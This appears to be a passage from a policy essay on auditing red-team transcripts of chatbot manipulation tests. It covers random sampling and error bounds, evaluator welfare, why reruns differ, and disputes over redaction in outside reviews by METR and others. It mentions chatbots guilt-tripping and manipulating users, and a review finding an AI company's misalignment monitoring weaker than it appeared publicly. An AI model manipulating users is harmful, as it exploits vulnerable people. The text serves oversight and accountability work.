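She also has to separate errors from differences of judgement. An error is a label that contradicts the written rules or the text, such as "clean" on a transcript in which the chatbot asks Walter how he can do this to it. If two competent graders would disagree about one transcript in ten, the chance that they would agree on all 150 is less than one in a million, so a perfect score would suggest that somebody had shown her the original labels. She should report disagreements over borderline cases separately, because they show how much the 5% depends on who graded the transcripts.

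Reading 150 transcripts at six minutes each takes 15 hours, which is enough time to check for one tactic but not to label every line. Full labelling, at the 20 minutes per conversation allowed earlier, would take 50 hours. The auditor is a witness in the sense used earlier, and she can't choose her topics because the transcripts are drawn at random. A company's welfare arrangements may cover its own evaluators but not someone who works for a regulator or a nonprofit, so her contract should give her the same cap on hours, right to pass a transcript to a colleague and access to counselling as the company's evaluators. At six hours a week, the 15 hours of reading would take two and a half weeks.

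A more thorough audit exposes the auditor to more manipulative material. A random sample of 150 transcripts would include, on average, seven or eight of the 100 that the company labelled manipulative. If she instead reread all 100, plus 150 of the rest, she would know exactly how many were wrongly labelled, but the work would take 25 hours and include every manipulative transcript the company had found. A company has more reason to overlook manipulation than to invent it, so many audits can probably skip the extra reading.

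If the company had picked the 150 transcripts itself, she would have learned almost nothing about the other 1,850 in her 15 hours. Even if 400 of the 2,000 labels were wrong, the company could have picked all 150 from the 1,600 correct ones. A random sample of 150 would almost certainly include some of the wrong labels. A hand-picked sample can prove only that something happened at least once, so it could show that the model *can* threaten a user but not that it rarely does. Gillespie and colleagues mention a worry that red teaming may be "security theater", staged to reassure the public, and an audit of hand-picked transcripts would do little to address it.

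A company could also interfere with a random sample by declaring some of the transcripts too sensitive to show. The auditor should count every transcript she can't check as an error when she calculates the limit. If the company withholds five of the 150 and the other 145 are correct, the limit rises from about 2% to about 7%, which gives the company a reason to redact less.

Sometimes the auditor will need to ask K7 what she meant by a message. The record-keeper can pass on the question and her answer without revealing her name. Interviews are a normal part of outside reviews. In 2025, METR used them, along with internal documents and written answers, to review an Anthropic risk report.

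### Why rerunning the test is not a substitute

If a new team repeats the tests, it produces its own transcripts, so the first team's may not need to be shared. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups apply their own methods to early versions of its models, which is valuable because outsiders may look for things the company did not think of. But repeating the tests exposes more people to manipulative models, and a different result doesn't prove that the first team was wrong.

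*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and cut them into stretches of up to 20 messages. The researchers gave each tested model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and recorded its reply. The study used 589 conversation histories containing 12,591 messages. Most of the original replies had come from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o behaved much better when the researchers ran it again.

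Moore and colleagues explain that they had selected the original conversations because they were harmful, so a fresh set of replies would tend to be milder. The original chatbot may also have used different hidden instructions, memories of earlier conversations or a slightly different version of the model. An auditor who knew only the second result might instead accuse the first team of exaggerating. A red team can make reruns more informative by recording the exact model version, the instructions and the contents of any memory in the sealed original. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), says that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and that the software around a model can affect the results.

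Redaction makes replaying even harder, because a model given "a family dish" may not respond as it did to "my father's fish soup". A rerun therefore needs the original text, which an auditor could send from the company's secure system without reading the private parts.

SPIRALS, the Stanford group behind this research, invites people to describe harmful experiences with chatbots and lets them choose whether to send the transcript. Red teams could offer the same choice for welfare reports, so that an evaluator can describe a bad session without handing over the conversation. This would not work for audits, because if evaluators could withhold transcripts, the remaining ones would no longer be a random sample, and evaluators would probably withhold the most distressing sessions first. Anyone who reuses donated conversations also has a duty to tell the donors, because replaying the conversations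 usually means sending the donors' words to the companies that run the tested models.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

AI companies have begun to give outsiders access to confidential evidence. The agreements mostly cover general risk assessments, not transcripts of manipulation tests, but in both cases it matters who controls what the public can read.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. Confidential examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

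In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that over eleven weeks METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models and talked to researchers, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. This was much better access than METR had for its earlier review, which Anthropic could have vetoed but which appeared in full. This time METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The most likely reason for the difference is that a company has more to remove when evaluators see more of its secrets.

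METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust. According to Brinsa, METR thought readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how a public version can mislead without containing a false statement. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's best estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that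 they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A red team could mislead readers in the same way by publishing "below 10%" for a manipulation rate that it privately puts at 9.7% and suspects is higher.

Britain's Parliament then asked for the missing evidence. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to the House of Commons business committee, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, and asked for a confidential copy within a week.

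The company's argument doesn't fully answer Byrne's request. The risk that competitors will learn from a document is a reason not to publish it, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that offers to read it in confidence. Politicians and their staff may leak the document, and a company may reasonably ask how the committee would store it. The same reasoning applies to a red-team transcript. K7's privacy may justify removing a passage from the public copy, and a prompt that works as a scam script certainly does, but neither justifies refusing to show an auditor the chatbot's reply.

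Anthropic set out more formal terms for outside evaluators on 15 October, three weeks before METR published its November assessment. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. By the same logic, a vendor that supplies a company's red-teamers should not audit their transcripts. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto their findings. Anthropic may require redactions only within categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls within them. In a transcript audit,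 it would be better for someone independent to decide.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each assess the company within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may be reasonable while developers fix a fault, but a chatbot could be manipulating bereaved users in the meantime, so the agreement should set a date after which the auditor can publish anyway.

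Even extracts from a model's output can count as sensitive. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was redacted from its published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning (the working it writes before it answers). He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. In a manipulation test, though, the reasoning may be the best evidence of whether a model meant to make Walter feel guilty, so an auditor should be able to read it even if the public can't.

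For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR opened the public version by stating that, except where noted, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. An auditor of transcripts could include the same statement with almost no effort, provided her contract gives her the right to omit it when it isn't true.

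EU rules give a regulator some evidence to examine without such an agreement. Under the code of practice, a company's report to the AI Office must explain how it carried out its evaluations and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one, and the office can ask for more. Five samples show what a test looked like, but they prove little about how accurately its outputs were labelled. Even if all five labels were right, the error rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The public gets less, because companies have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out commercially sensitive information.

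In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works with METR, thinks arrangements that end in a verdict require too much trust from outsiders. Cotra accepts that outsiders must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but wants outsiders to see enough evidence to make the difficult scientific judgements themselves. Publishing that evidence would let companies learn from one another, bring in scientists with different incentives and make it harder for companies to hire overly friendly evaluators. Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible. For one investigation, METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

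Her argument is strong for the model's side of a transcript but weaker for the evaluator's. If a company publishes a random sample of 200 chatbot replies, with its labels and a neutral summary of what preceded each, any reader can judge whether the grader was too lenient. Testing a chatbot did not make K7 a public figure, and readers rarely need her exact words to see that a reply was a guilt-trip. When they do, the auditor can vouch for the context.

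### Lessons from pilots and interview archives

Aviation has long persuaded people to report mistakes that could cost them their jobs. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, took over collecting the reports.

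Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System are confidential but not anonymous, so an analyst can phone the pilot to ask what happened. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the pilot's name and removes identifying details before adding the report to a public database. Under certain conditions, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

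A red team could run a small version of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System for its own near-misses, such as an evaluator who kept talking to the companion app at home or a brief that pushed someone too far. An outside organisation would need to collect the reports, since evaluators have the same reason to distrust their employer that pilots had to distrust the FAA. But the system can't replace an audit. Pilots choose what to report, so nobody can use the database to calculate how often a hazard occurs, and once NASA has removed a reporter's name, nobody can ask that person a follow-up question.

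From 2001 to 2006, a Boston College project recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from the Northern Ireland conflict, who had agreed to talk on the understanding that the tapes would stay closed until they died. In 2011 the US government demanded some of the tapes at the request of the British authorities, and American courts eventually made the college hand over part of the collection. The interviewees had been promised more confidentiality than American law could guarantee. A company that seals K7's original transcript should promise confidentiality only as far as the law allows, and should keep only the details it needs in the transcript.

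The sociologist Alice Goffman avoided that danger by destroying her field notes for *On the Run* (2014), a study of young men in Philadelphia who were hiding from the police. No court could demand the notes after that. But when critics questioned parts of the book, nobody could use the notes to settle the dispute.

The UK Data Service, a national archive, balances access with confidentiality by offering some collections openly and others only to registered users who accept conditions. Trained researchers use the most sensitive collections in a secure environment, and staff check their results before releasing them. An auditor could likewise read the 150 transcripts on a locked system and take away a count of errors and a list of disputed labels, but no copies of the transcripts.
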